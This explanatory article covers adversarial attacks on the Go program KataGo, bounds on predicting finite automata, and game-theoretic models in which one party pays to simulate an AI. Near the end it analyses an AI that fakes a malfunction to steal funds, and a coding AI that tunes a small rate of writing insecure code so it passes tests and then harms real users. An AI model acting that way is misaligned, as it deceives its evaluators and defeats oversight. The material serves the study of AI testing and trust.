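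The second adversary also beat KataGo without the ban. The last column of the table estimates compute from the number of network evaluations, ignoring any that the programs store and reuse.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games | KataGo's compute per move, relative to the adversary's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 | Under 0.03 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 | 13 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 | 3,300 |
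| 10 million | 72% | 50 | 33,000 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo with somewhat more than 128 visits is already stronger than any human. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. In five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move, and it chose a losing one each time.

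### What the expensive version added

A more accurate simulation most clearly helped the first adversary, which had trained only against KataGo without search. When KataGo used 8 visits, this adversary won 15.3 percent of games with the less accurate simulation and 87.8 percent with the more accurate one, which took more compute. Giving the less accurate version more visits did not help, so the extra compute was more useful for predicting KataGo than for searching more positions. When KataGo used 16 visits, however, even the more accurate version won only 8 percent. KataGo's search was by then finding good replies to the adversary's trick, and predicting those replies was of little use because the adversary had no other way to win.

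Against KataGo with up to 128 visits, the second adversary's lower-compute version already won so often that the higher-compute version could not improve on it. Beyond 128 visits, the higher-compute version needed too much compute to test in full, so the researchers tried shorter simulations. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, the adversary lost nine, five of them after reaching a winning position. A Go expert identified the last winning position in each of those five games, and the researchers varied how many visits the adversary simulated at each of KataGo's turns.

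| Simulated KataGo visits | Blunders avoided, out of five |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 5 |

Simulating 100 visits adds at most 600 × 100 = 60,000 evaluations to a move, or 6 percent of KataGo's million evaluations. Five positions are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, but they suggest that a simulator can gain from running a shortened version of a counterpart it lacks the compute to run in full. It is unknown whether this also works for a language model that reasons at length, since cutting its reasoning short may change its answer in unpredictable ways.

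### The smaller side won

KataGo was larger than its adversary by most measures. Its network had 46.6 million parameters, and the adversary's had 1.0 million. Training the second adversary took 14 percent of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo, or 10 percent by the later estimate of Tseng and colleagues. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 percent, won 94 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and the ban on early passing. During games, the adversary used more compute than KataGo only when KataGo searched very little.

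The adversary needed enough compute to run KataGo's network hundreds of times per move. Training it also took compute to play KataGo's side of about a million games. KataGo's own training used more than 50 times as many games, but the adversary's games took a lot of compute because KataGo searched up to 131,072 positions per move towards the end of the adversary's training. The adversary's developers had to do this training only once, because KataGo's weights did not change.

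The adversary had specialised in one opponent's mistakes and did not become a strong Go player. On a public Go server it ranked at about the level of a novice, and an author who was new to the game beat it.

### Finding the weakness and using it

The trained adversary sometimes won even without a correct copy of its opponent's network. Wang and colleagues had it play two other strong Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, while its search still simulated KataGo. It won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

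Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the authors, did much better without a copy of his opponent's network. After studying the adversary's games, he won 14 of 15 against a top-ranked KataGo program on the same server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, and he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to replicate.

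The copy was therefore most valuable for finding the weakness. Many people had used KataGo since 2019, but the researchers know of nobody who had exploited it before. Once the adversary's games were available, a human could use the method against programs whose networks he had never run. So keeping an agent's weights secret may give it limited protection if a public agent has the same weaknesses.

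It is less clear how much the copy still helped the adversary during play. Tseng and colleagues tested three later adversaries against opponents with 512 visits. The adversaries won 81 to 91 percent of games when they searched with 600 visits, and 13 to 29 percent when they did not search and so never queried the opponent's network. But removing the search also removes the adversary's ability to look ahead. To isolate the value of the copy, an experimenter would have to keep the 600 visits and replace only the network that predicts the opponent.

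### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, and also tested two other defences. For the first, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, each against a frozen copy of the other. For the second, they built a new Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. KataGo's convolutional network built up its representation of the board from neighbouring points, which seemed a possible reason why it misjudged large rings.

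The researchers trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows how these did when the defended program used 65,536 visits.

| Defended program | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, relative to the defended program's |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer program | 78% | 467% |

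The transformer program is an exception to the pattern of attackers using less training compute than their targets, because its own training was brief. The adversary's figure also includes the compute used to train the original adversary it started from. The additional training took 409 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics chip), compared with 563 for the transformer program.

All four of these adversaries won by capturing rings. Another adversary used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version with 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

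*Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, reports that finding new attacks on the defended versions took more training compute than attacking an undefended KataGo. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. Each defender soon learned to beat the adversary it faced, but that did not protect it from the next one.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates transformer layers with convolutional ones. In a test on 24 games with ring patterns, it cut the original adversary's success rate from 70 to 24 percent. This test is weaker than the one the earlier defences failed, in which the adversary was trained against the defended network. KataGo added support for transformers in 2026, but since the transformer program was defeated, there is little reason to expect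 that this alone will remove the weakness.

### How Go differs from bargaining

Go is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's win is the other's loss. Game theorists have proved that simulation favours the simulator in such games, so the result went in the expected direction. In a negotiation, both sides can gain, and a seller that expects a buyer to exploit it can refuse to deal, an option KataGo did not have.

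Both Go players also see the whole board, so the adversary could always give KataGo's network the exact input that KataGo would have. A buyer with a seller's weights, by contrast, may not have the seller's prompt. The adversary learned from the network only how KataGo would act, because KataGo had no private information to reveal.

Finally, KataGo searched as if its adversary judged positions the way KataGo did, instead of modeling the adversary itself, and its weights stayed fixed while the adversary trained. The adversary therefore avoided the regress of simulating an opponent that was simulating it. The nine-round experiment came closer to mutual simulation, but the two sides took turns training, so each trained against an opponent whose weights were fixed. The side that had trained last usually had the advantage, although some of the adversaries had little success against opponents that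 searched more. A negotiating agent is in the same position as the side that trained first if its weights are public and its owner rarely updates them.

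## Finite automata of unequal size: how much larger a predictor must be

The adversary that beat KataGo could run KataGo's network. A player without a copy of its opponent has to infer the opponent's habits from the moves it sees. Game theorists have worked out how much larger than its opponent a player must be to do this when both are finite automata, machines simple enough that their size can be measured exactly.

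### Machines with *n* states

A finite automaton with *n* states is always in exactly one of them. Each state comes with a move to play, and a table gives the next state for every move the opponent might make. This automaton has three states and starts in state 1:

| State | Move | Next state if the opponent plays heads | Next state if the opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 2 | 1 |
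| 2 | heads | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | tails | 1 | 2 |

In the game of odds and evens, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. Evens wins a point from Odds if the choices match, and Odds wins a point from Evens if they differ. They repeat this forever, and each player's payoff is its average per round. If Evens is the predictor and always knows Odds's next move, Odds averages −1. If Odds tosses a fair coin every round, both players average 0, whatever Evens does.

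The automata in this model cannot randomize their moves during play, but their owners can pick an automaton at random before the game starts, and the other side does not see which one.

### Why a polynomial advantage is worth nothing

In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1993) proved two results for every zero-sum game. If Odds has *n* states and the number of states in Evens grows only polynomially in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰, Evens's advantage shrinks to zero as *n* grows. If Evens is exponentially larger, it can hold Odds to the payoff Odds would get if Evens knew Odds's moves in advance.

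Odds can defend itself against a polynomially larger opponent by tossing a coin *n* times before the game and building an automaton that plays the results in order, over and over. This takes *n* states, because the results are built into the automaton's fixed table. Evens could win every round after the first pass if it remembered the sequence, but it would have to hold the tosses in its changing state. That takes a separate state for each of the 2ⁿ possible results, so an automaton with a million states can remember only about 20 tosses.

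Evens's state at the start of each pass through the sequence determines how it will play for the next *n* rounds. Starting from any one state, Evens has a 50 percent chance of matching in each round. With *n* = 1,000, the probability of matching at least 600 times is at most about 2 in a billion. If Evens has a million states, the probability that at least one of them leads to 600 or more matches is therefore at most about 0.2 percent.

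The same reasoning bounds how often larger predictors can win. As *n* grows, Odds can keep Evens from winning more than about 68 percent of rounds if Evens has 2^(0.1*n*) states, 89 percent if it has 2^(0.5*n*), and 99 percent if it has 2^(0.9*n*).

### Identifying the opponent

An *n*-state automaton for this game has 2ⁿ possible assignments of moves, *n*²ⁿ tables and *n* starting states. For *n* = 10, that makes about 10²⁴ automata, although many behave identically. In the working-paper version of the proof, Ben-Porath (1991) gives the predictor *n* states for each possible opponent, or about 10²⁵ states. The predictor plays until the opponent's moves show which automaton the opponent could be, and then switches to the states that beat that automaton.

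Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996), in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, object that such a machine amounts to a table of every possible state of the world and doesn't really learn. It would also take unacceptably long to build.

The predictor can be much smaller because it doesn't need to know the opponent's whole table. It only needs to find one repeating sequence of moves on which it always wins. In 1997, Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gave a construction that works by guessing:

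1. Evens has a long list of random sequences, each *n* moves long. It plays the first one for as long as its moves match Odds's.
2. If a move fails to match, Evens goes on to the next sequence.
3. If all *n* moves match, Odds must have returned to a state it was in earlier, because it has only *n* states. Evens guesses which round that was and repeats its own moves from there.
4. If the guess is right, Odds repeats its moves too, and Evens wins every round from then on. If not, Evens eventually fails to match and goes on to the next sequence.

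Each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/(*n*2ⁿ). For *n* = 10, a list of 51,200 sequences takes 512,000 states and fails against a given opponent less than 1 percent of the time. With a list twelve times as long, the failure probabilities for all 10²⁴ possible opponents add up to less than 1 percent, so at least one automaton with 6.1 million states must beat every opponent.

Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, proved that a single automaton with 2ⁿ times a polynomial in *n* states can defeat every *n*-state automaton, losing only finitely many rounds, and that no automaton with substantially fewer than 2ⁿ states can do so. Makarov later noted on the paper's page that others had already proved all its main results in more general form, as an anonymous reviewer had pointed out. Neyman's chapter, for example, covers every zero-sum game.

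The lower limit follows from the repeated coin tosses. Suppose Evens has started to win every round against one such sequence. At the start of a pass, its state must determine its next *n* moves, because in those rounds it will only see Odds make the same moves as it does. Different sequences therefore require different states, so Evens needs at least 2ⁿ states to win this way against all 2ⁿ sequences.

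Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found the threshold for zero-sum games in general. To be sure of predicting an *n*-state opponent whatever the payoffs, a player needs about *a*ⁿ states, where *a* is the number of moves available to whichever player has fewer. In rock-paper-scissors that is about 3ⁿ. In odds and evens, where the threshold is about 2ⁿ, a predictor with 1.999ⁿ states already wins nearly every round, so there is no sudden jump at the threshold. They left open how well smaller predictors can do against the best possible defence.

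Size also matters in games where both sides can gain. Two players who meet repeatedly can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each at least the minimum the other could force on it, because each can threaten to punish the other. Neyman and Spencer show that once one player is above the threshold, the smaller player's minimum falls to what it would get if the larger player knew its moves, and the larger player's minimum rises to what it can secure with that knowledge. But the larger player does not always profit. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet found that a player limited to finite automata can sometimes "blackmail" an unlimited one.

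### What a copy changes

Against a known automaton with *n* states, some best response has at most *n* states. Abreu and Rubinstein published this result in 1988, and *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) restates and proves it.

We can see why by drawing the opponent as a graph, with a point for each of its states and an arrow from each point for every move a player could make there. Each arrow leads to the opponent's next state and is labeled with the move's payoff. Any way of playing is a walk along the arrows. A finite automaton's walk must eventually repeat itself, so its average payoff cannot be higher than that of the best loop it can reach. The best response takes a shortest path to that loop and stays on it, using one state for each point it visits.

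Evens wins every round against the three-state automaton above by playing heads once and then alternating between heads and tails, starting with heads.

Ben-Porath's construction also covers a predictor that knows only that its opponent is one of *r* automata with *n* states each. For this predictor, *n* × *r* states are enough. A predictor that knows the opponent's table but not its starting state has *n* candidates, so it needs at most *n*² states.

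| What Evens knows about Odds's automaton | States that are enough | For *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it has *n* states | 2ⁿ times a polynomial in *n* | 6.1 million |
| Its table but not its starting state | *n*² | 100 |
| Its table and its starting state | *n* | 10 |

Access to the opponent's machine thus reduces the size a predictor needs from exponential in the opponent's size to roughly equal to it. This comparison is an inference that combines the results on unknown opponents with the result on known opponents. For a language model, the weights are roughly analogous to the transition table and the prompt to the starting state. A buyer that has the seller's weights but not its prompt is in the middle row, and its disadvantage depends on how many prompts it has to consider.

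If each additional state lowers a player's payoff even slightly, a player that knows its opponent has no reason to be larger than it. Muhammad and Joseph show that when two automata are best responses to each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they must have the same number of states. Otherwise the player with the larger automaton could switch to one no larger than its opponent's and earn at least as much. Their result assumes that each player chooses one automaton with certainty. Odds and evens has no equilibrium of that kind, because two players cannot both predict and outwit each other.

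The number of states measures only the resources needed to carry out a strategy. Ben-Porath deliberately leaves aside the resources needed to find one. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that a best response to known automata can be found in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, found that the problem becomes hard when a player is uncertain which automaton it faces, unless the number of possibilities is fixed in advance.

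### Memory is cheap, but finding a password is slow

A computer with *b* bits of memory can be in 2ᵇ different states, so a predictor with 2ⁿ states needs only *n* bits, which for *n* = 1,000,000 is 125 kilobytes. Since exponentially more states can require only modestly more memory, the savings in the table may not matter for an ordinary computer.

Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* confirms this for odds and evens. It describes an efficient program that learns to beat any finite automaton without having a copy of it. The program learns something about its opponent from every round it loses, and the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with the opponent's size.

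In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, they found that learning can take exponentially many rounds. Their example is an automaton that defects until its opponent has played a secret sequence of moves, its password, and then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. With 21 states, it can have a password of 20 moves, and there are about a million of these. Any search method will fail to find at least one of them within the first million rounds. Until it finds the password, the searcher earns at most 1 per round. A player with a copy of the automaton can read off the password, enter it in 20 rounds and earn 4 per round from then on.

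Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1995) explain the difference between the two games in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries*. In odds and evens, a player only has to predict its opponent. In other games, the player may have to steer its opponent into a state where the opponent is willing to cooperate, and it can't learn how to do that by watching the opponent's present behaviour. For example, a seller may give a discount only after a particular sequence of offers.

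Even in odds and evens, a player may fail to predict an opponent by observing it if the opponent is not a small automaton. Freund and colleagues note that a small circuit can compute a pseudo-random function, whose outputs look like coin tosses to any efficient program that lacks the secret key. Such an opponent may have exponentially many states when written out as an automaton. An observer cannot expect to learn to predict it efficiently, but a player with a copy of the circuit, including the key, can compute each move as easily as the opponent does.

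### A small machine with a copy of a large one

The result on known opponents guarantees a best response no larger than the opponent, but that response may still be too large for a much smaller player. Whether a smaller automaton can use its knowledge of the opponent depends on how far the opponent's behaviour can be compressed. For example, two states are enough to beat a million-state automaton that only alternates between heads and tails.

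An opponent at the other extreme repeats a random sequence of 10,000 moves. There are about 10²⁴ ten-state automata, and each has a probability below 10⁻⁸⁶ of matching 60 percent of such a sequence. For almost every sequence, therefore, no ten-state automaton can match that much, even if its designer has the whole sequence. Neyman proved more generally that a player whose automaton is sufficiently larger than its opponent's can commit to one fixed sequence, without keeping it secret, and the opponent can do hardly better than chance.

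Most opponents are presumably somewhere between these extremes. A best response uses states only for the part of the opponent's behaviour that it encounters, so a large opponent may still have a weakness that a small automaton can exploit. KataGo's failure to recognise threatened rings was simple enough for a human to learn to exploit. But the theorems give no way to tell in advance whether a neural network has such a weakness.

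### From automata to language models

A language model that reads at most *K* tokens at a time can be treated as a machine with finitely many states, one for each text that fits in its window.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) both set out this equivalence. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens has 10^500,000 states. Most of these states are gibberish texts, and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* estimates a much smaller effective number by counting only plausible continuations. If ten tokens could plausibly follow at each point, the number would still be about 10^100,000.

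At that scale, the bounds on the number of states have no practical meaning. No computer could store a table with a row for each state, let alone one with 2ⁿ rows. A language model computes each next step from its weights instead of storing such a table. A simulator with a copy of the weights can do the same, using the compute it takes to run the model.

Another difference from these automata is that language models can choose at random while they play. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* describes a language model as equivalent to a Markov chain, in which the current state determines only the probabilities of the next one. Neyman notes that allowing random moves makes the theory of zero-sum games between automata trivial. In odds and evens, a one-state automaton that tosses a fair coin every round is safe from a predictor of any size that cannot reproduce the tosses.

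A version of the result on known opponents does hold for players that randomise. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) shows that if a player's opponents base their moves only on the last *κ* rounds, some best response also depends only on those rounds. An agent with a copy of such an opponent therefore doesn't need to remember more rounds than the opponent does, but finding a best response may still take far more compute than the opponent uses to choose its moves.

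## A trust game in which one side can pay to simulate the other

The results on automata show how large a machine must be to exploit an opponent whose program is already fixed. In practice, whoever writes the opponent's program may know that someone could run a copy of it, and that doing so costs money. Kovařík and colleagues modeled both conditions in what they call a simulation game, an ordinary two-player game in which one player can also pay a fixed cost to learn what the other will do and respond to it.

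### The game without simulation

Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If she hands over the money and the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and the company split evenly. But the company may have instructed the AI to defect by pretending to malfunction while moving all $150,000 to the company. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, Alice's first. The AI's payoff is what the company gets.

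| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the AI defects with probability *d*, Alice's expected payoff from trusting it is 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 25 − 125*d*, which is positive only if *d* is below 20 percent. But an AI that Alice trusts gets 150 by defecting and 25 by cooperating, so it would always defect. In every Nash equilibrium, Alice walks out and both sides get nothing, although each would get 25 if Alice trusted the AI and it cooperated.

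### The equilibrium with simulation

Now suppose the company shares the AI's code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in an isolated test environment and find out for certain what it will do. She then trusts it if it is going to cooperate and walks out if it is not. The AI either does not learn that she has simulated it or cannot react to the fact. This adds a row to the table:

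| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

In the equilibrium where they do business, Alice and the AI both play mixed strategies. If the AI always cooperated, Alice could save the 7 by trusting it without simulating, and if she always did that, the AI would defect. Each side therefore picks its actions with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its own options.

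Simulating is worth 25(1 − *d*) − 7 = 18 − 25*d* to Alice. This equals the value of blind trust, 25 − 125*d*, when *d* = 0.07, so the AI defects 7 percent of the time.

The AI gets 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice has simulated it. It gets 150 by defecting if she trusts it blindly, and nothing if she simulates it. If she trusts blindly with probability *t*, the AI is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when 150*t* = 25. Alice therefore trusts blindly with probability 1/6 and simulates with probability 5/6.

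Alice's expected gain is 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, and the AI's is 25. In a thousand such deals, the AI would defect about 70 times. Alice would catch about 58 defections and lose her savings in the other 12. She gains 8.75 less per deal on average than she would with an AI that always cooperates. Simulations account for 5.83 of this, theft for 1.46, including the profit of 25 she misses each time, and the deals she walks away from for another 1.46.

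Knowing the AI's action saves Alice from losing 100 whenever it defects, so the information is worth 100*d* to her, where *d* is the AI's defection rate. At a defection rate of 7 percent, the information is worth 7, which equals the price of the simulation. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the information's value equals the price of simulation in every equilibrium in which the simulator sometimes simulates and sometimes does not.

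The option to simulate does not guarantee that Alice and the AI will do business. If the AI defects at least 72 percent of the time, simulating costs Alice more than she can expect to earn from the times it cooperates, so she leaves without simulating. The AI then has no reason to change, and both sides still get nothing. This equilibrium exists alongside the better one whenever simulation has a positive cost.

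### Cheaper simulation does not mean more simulation

If simulation costs *c* instead of 7, the same calculation gives a defection rate of *c*/100 and a gain of 25 − 1.25*c* for Alice.

| Simulation cost | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice's gain | AI's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 |

Alice simulates equally often whatever simulation costs, because her simulation rate has to keep the AI indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the AI's payoffs do not depend on what she pays. Her rate depends on how much the AI could gain by defecting. If theft brought the AI 300 instead of 150, she would have to simulate eleven times out of twelve. When simulation costs less, the AI defects less often, because a smaller risk of defection is enough to make simulation worth paying for.

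Kovařík and colleagues show that this equilibrium disappears when simulation costs more than 20. Simulation would then be worthwhile only if the AI defected more than 20 percent of the time, and at that rate Alice would rather walk out. The company therefore has good reason to bring the cost below 20 but gains nothing from reducing it further.

If someone paid Alice to simulate, she would always do it and the AI would always cooperate. A follow-up, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, argues that a subsidy probably would not achieve this in practice, because Alice would be tempted to do a careless analysis and keep some of the money.

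Other games follow the same pattern, but their equilibria may change abruptly at more than one simulation cost. Between these breakpoints, the simulator's strategy stays the same while the simulated party's changes in proportion to the cost. Kovařík and colleagues construct games with *n* actions per player that have at least 2ⁿ breakpoints.

### Trust games in general

Alice's simulation rate also follows from what the AI stands to gain and lose by defecting. The AI gains 125 if she trusts it blindly and loses 25 if she simulates, so the odds that she simulates must be 125 to 25, or 5 to 1. If the AI can cheat in several ways, she has to deter the one with the highest ratio of gain to loss. Suppose it could also steal a smaller amount and end up with 60, and Alice would still walk out if she found out. The AI would then gain 35 or lose 25. Simulating 58 percent of the time would deter this,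 so the larger theft would still determine her rate.

Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as one in which both players would do better than in any Nash equilibrium if the simulated party could openly commit to an action beforehand. Alice's game qualifies because both sides would earn 25 if the AI could bind itself to cooperate. They prove that in every such game, if simulation is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation. The proof assumes that when several responses are equally good for the simulator, the simulated party gets the same payoff whichever one she picks.

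In this equilibrium, the simulated party mostly plays the action it would have committed to, and deviates just often enough to make simulation worth its cost. As the cost approaches zero, so does the rate of deviation. Cheap simulation is therefore nearly as effective as a binding promise, but only when a lack of trust is the sole obstacle to cooperation.

### Zero-sum games favour the simulator

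In a zero-sum game, only the simulator can benefit from the option to simulate. She can ignore it and play as before, so she cannot end up with less than she could already secure. Anything she gains comes from the other player.

In an example by Kovařík and colleagues, one player picks a number and the other guesses it. The guesser wins 1 from the picker for a right guess and pays the picker 1 for a wrong one. With ten numbers, the guesser loses 0.8 per round on average. If the guesser can pay 0.5 to simulate the picker and learn the number, it does so every round and gains 0.5 after the fee. The picker goes from winning 0.8 per round on average to losing 1. Unlike Alice's AI, the picker cannot make simulation less attractive by cooperating, because any number loses once the guesser knows it.

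The Go program that searched with KataGo's network was in the guesser's position. The picker would want to make simulation as hard as possible, for example by keeping its weights secret.

### A password that simulation would reveal

Outside zero-sum games, simulation can help or harm either player, and in some games it hurts the simulator even when it is free. Kovařík and colleagues also give an example in which it hurts both players.

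Ann proposes a joint business to Ben. If he accepts, each earns 100. Ben then puts his share in an account and chooses a four-letter password for it, which Ann can try to guess. If she guesses right, she ends up with 200 and Ben with −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail, which gives her −999 and Ben 123. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, so Ann doesn't try, and both keep their 100.

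Now suppose Ann can simulate Ben choosing his password. If the simulation costs her less than 100, she does better by stealing than by being honest. Ben expects this and turns down the business, so both lose the 100 they would have earned. Ann would be better off if she could not simulate him, or if she could prove that she had not done so.

An intermediate cost of simulation can also be best. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game that is unfair to the simulator if she never simulates and to the other player if she always does. Either player can refuse to play, so they can profit only when simulation is neither free nor too expensive to use.

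### What the model assumes

In these games, the simulator learns exactly what the other party will do, including the result of any random choice. Alice's equilibrium can survive some error. If a simulation reports the wrong action 5 percent of the time, the two conditions give a defection rate of 8.6 percent and a simulation rate of 88 percent, and Alice earns 14.3 instead of 16.25. But if more than one report in seven is wrong, the AI does better by defecting even when Alice simulates every time, and trust breaks down. A model trained to imitate the AI from its past behaviour might well be that inaccurate.

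The simulator also always plays her best response to what she learns, so she cannot threaten to walk out on an AI that would treat her slightly unfairly but still leave her with a profit. This makes no difference in Alice's game, because she wants to walk out on a defector anyway, but it matters when the AI can choose how often to defect.

Only Alice can simulate the other player. If the AI could predict when she was going to trust it blindly, it could defect on exactly those occasions, and she would lose 100 each time.

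Finally, the model assumes that both sides know all the payoffs and the cost of simulation, so it does not cover a buyer who runs a copy of a seller to learn the lowest price the seller would accept. The company must also be willing to reveal how its AI will behave, and Kovařík and colleagues note that this may conflict with privacy or trade secrets.

### Learning the probabilities instead of the action

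A copy of a language model that makes its own random draws shows how likely the original is to cooperate, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. In the 2025 follow-up, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Sauerberg, Hammond and Conitzer study a simulator who learns only these probabilities.

How much Alice can learn by simulating the AI depends on when the random choice happens. If the company tosses a coin and sends her either an AI that always cooperates or one that always defects, she can find out which one she has by simulating it. If the AI tosses the coin itself after she has handed over the money, simulation can show her only that it cooperates half the time.

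The follow-up uses slightly different payoffs. Cooperation earns each side 20, defection gives Alice −100 and the AI 100, and a simulation costs Alice 2. If a simulation could show Alice the AI's action, then by the earlier reasoning the AI would defect 2 percent of the time. Alice would simulate 80 percent of the time and earn 17.6 on average, and the AI would average 20.

If Alice learns only that the AI cooperates with probability *q*, her expected gain from trusting it is 20*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 120*q* − 100. Suppose the company plans to send an AI that always cooperates. If it instead sent one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, Alice would still trust it after a simulation, because she would expect to gain 18.8. The same argument applies to any rate above 100/120, or about 83.3 percent. An AI just above that rate earns the company about 33.3 per deal instead of 20.

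At 85 percent, Alice would expect to gain exactly the 2 that the simulation cost her. But she has already paid by the time she sees the result, so the payment does not affect whether she trusts the AI, and the company can go below 85 percent. Alice can work out in advance that she would pay 2 to find an AI from which she gains almost nothing, so she does not simulate. The AI then has no reason to cooperate, so she walks out, however little the simulation would have cost.

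More generally, the follow-up proves that learning the probabilities never creates an equilibrium better for both players if the simulated party sees the simulator's move before acting and never chooses a response when another would be better for both. The simulated party can respond as harshly as possible to every move except one, and respond to that one in a way that leaves the simulator with no more than she could have guaranteed herself anyway. An AI that receives the money before deciding what to do with it is in this position.

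### Partial trust

Alice can benefit from knowing the probabilities if she has an option in between full trust and walking out. In the follow-up's example, she can secretly register her business in a place with higher taxes but safer banks. This lowers the profit but limits what the AI can steal.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts fully** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice trusts partially** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
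| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The AI cannot tell full trust from partial trust. For Alice, partial trust is worth 10*q* − 25(1 − *q*) = 35*q* − 25. Full trust is better when 120*q* − 100 is more than 35*q* − 25, which means that *q* must be above 75/85, or about 88.2 percent. (The paper prints 88.3.)

If the AI's cooperation rate falls below this threshold of 88.2 percent, a simulation no longer leads Alice to trust it fully. At the threshold, the AI earns 29.4 under full trust but only 11.8 under partial trust, so the company has a reason to stop there instead of going down to 83.3 percent. Alice's expected gain at the threshold is 5.9 before the cost of simulating.

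She still needs a reason to pay for the simulation. With a cost of 2, the formulas in the follow-up's appendix give the following equilibrium:

- The company sends an AI that cooperates 88.2 percent of the time in 92 percent of deals, and one that always defects in the other 8 percent.
- Alice simulates 31 percent of the time. She then fully trusts the AI that usually cooperates and walks out on the one that always defects.
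- The rest of the time, she gives the AI partial trust without simulating it.

Under partial trust, she would lose 25 to an AI that always defects, so being able to spot one is worth 0.08 × 25 = 2, which again equals the cost of simulating.

| What a simulation costing 2 reveals | Options other than walking out | Alice's gain | AI's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | Full trust | 17.6 | 20 |
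| The probabilities | Full trust | 0 | 0 |
| The probabilities | Full or partial trust | 3.4 | 17.2 |

Alice gains much less than when she could predict the action, because the AI can still lower its cooperation rate to the point where she is about to withdraw full trust. This equilibrium also requires cheaper simulation, since Alice does better to walk out if simulating costs more than about 4.8.

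Partial trust helps only if it offers Alice a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust does. Here it risks 25 to gain 10, while full trust risks 100 to gain 20. If she simply lent half as much money, she would risk 50 to gain 10, the same ratio as full trust, and an AI could again lower its cooperation rate to 83.3 percent without losing her full trust. The AI must also value full trust sufficiently more than partial trust, or the company would settle for partial trust and a lower cooperation rate.

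### Testing a copy several times under a fixed rule

Trust collapsed in the simpler game because Alice would accept an AI that cheats one time in six if she still gained on average. A simulator that can commit to a stricter rule may do better.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that runs a coding AI on 1,000 tests. The company uses the AI on 10,000 real tasks only if it writes no insecure code in the tests. The AI cannot tell tests from real tasks and remembers nothing between them, so it has to choose a single probability *p* of writing insecure code in each. If its only goal is to get insecure code into use, it maximises (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*, which is highest at *p* = 1/1,001. This AI has about a 37 percent chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it produces about ten pieces of insecure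 code. The tests catch most such AIs and limit the damage done by the rest.

The same approach works even better in Alice's game, where the AI also earns something by cooperating. If she commits to running a copy four times and walking out if it defects even once, an AI that cooperates with probability *q* has an expected payoff of *q*⁴ × (100 − 80*q*). This is highest at *q* = 1, so four runs are enough to make full cooperation the AI's best choice, although learning *q* exactly did not help her. With three runs, the AI would do best to cooperate 93.75 percent of the time.

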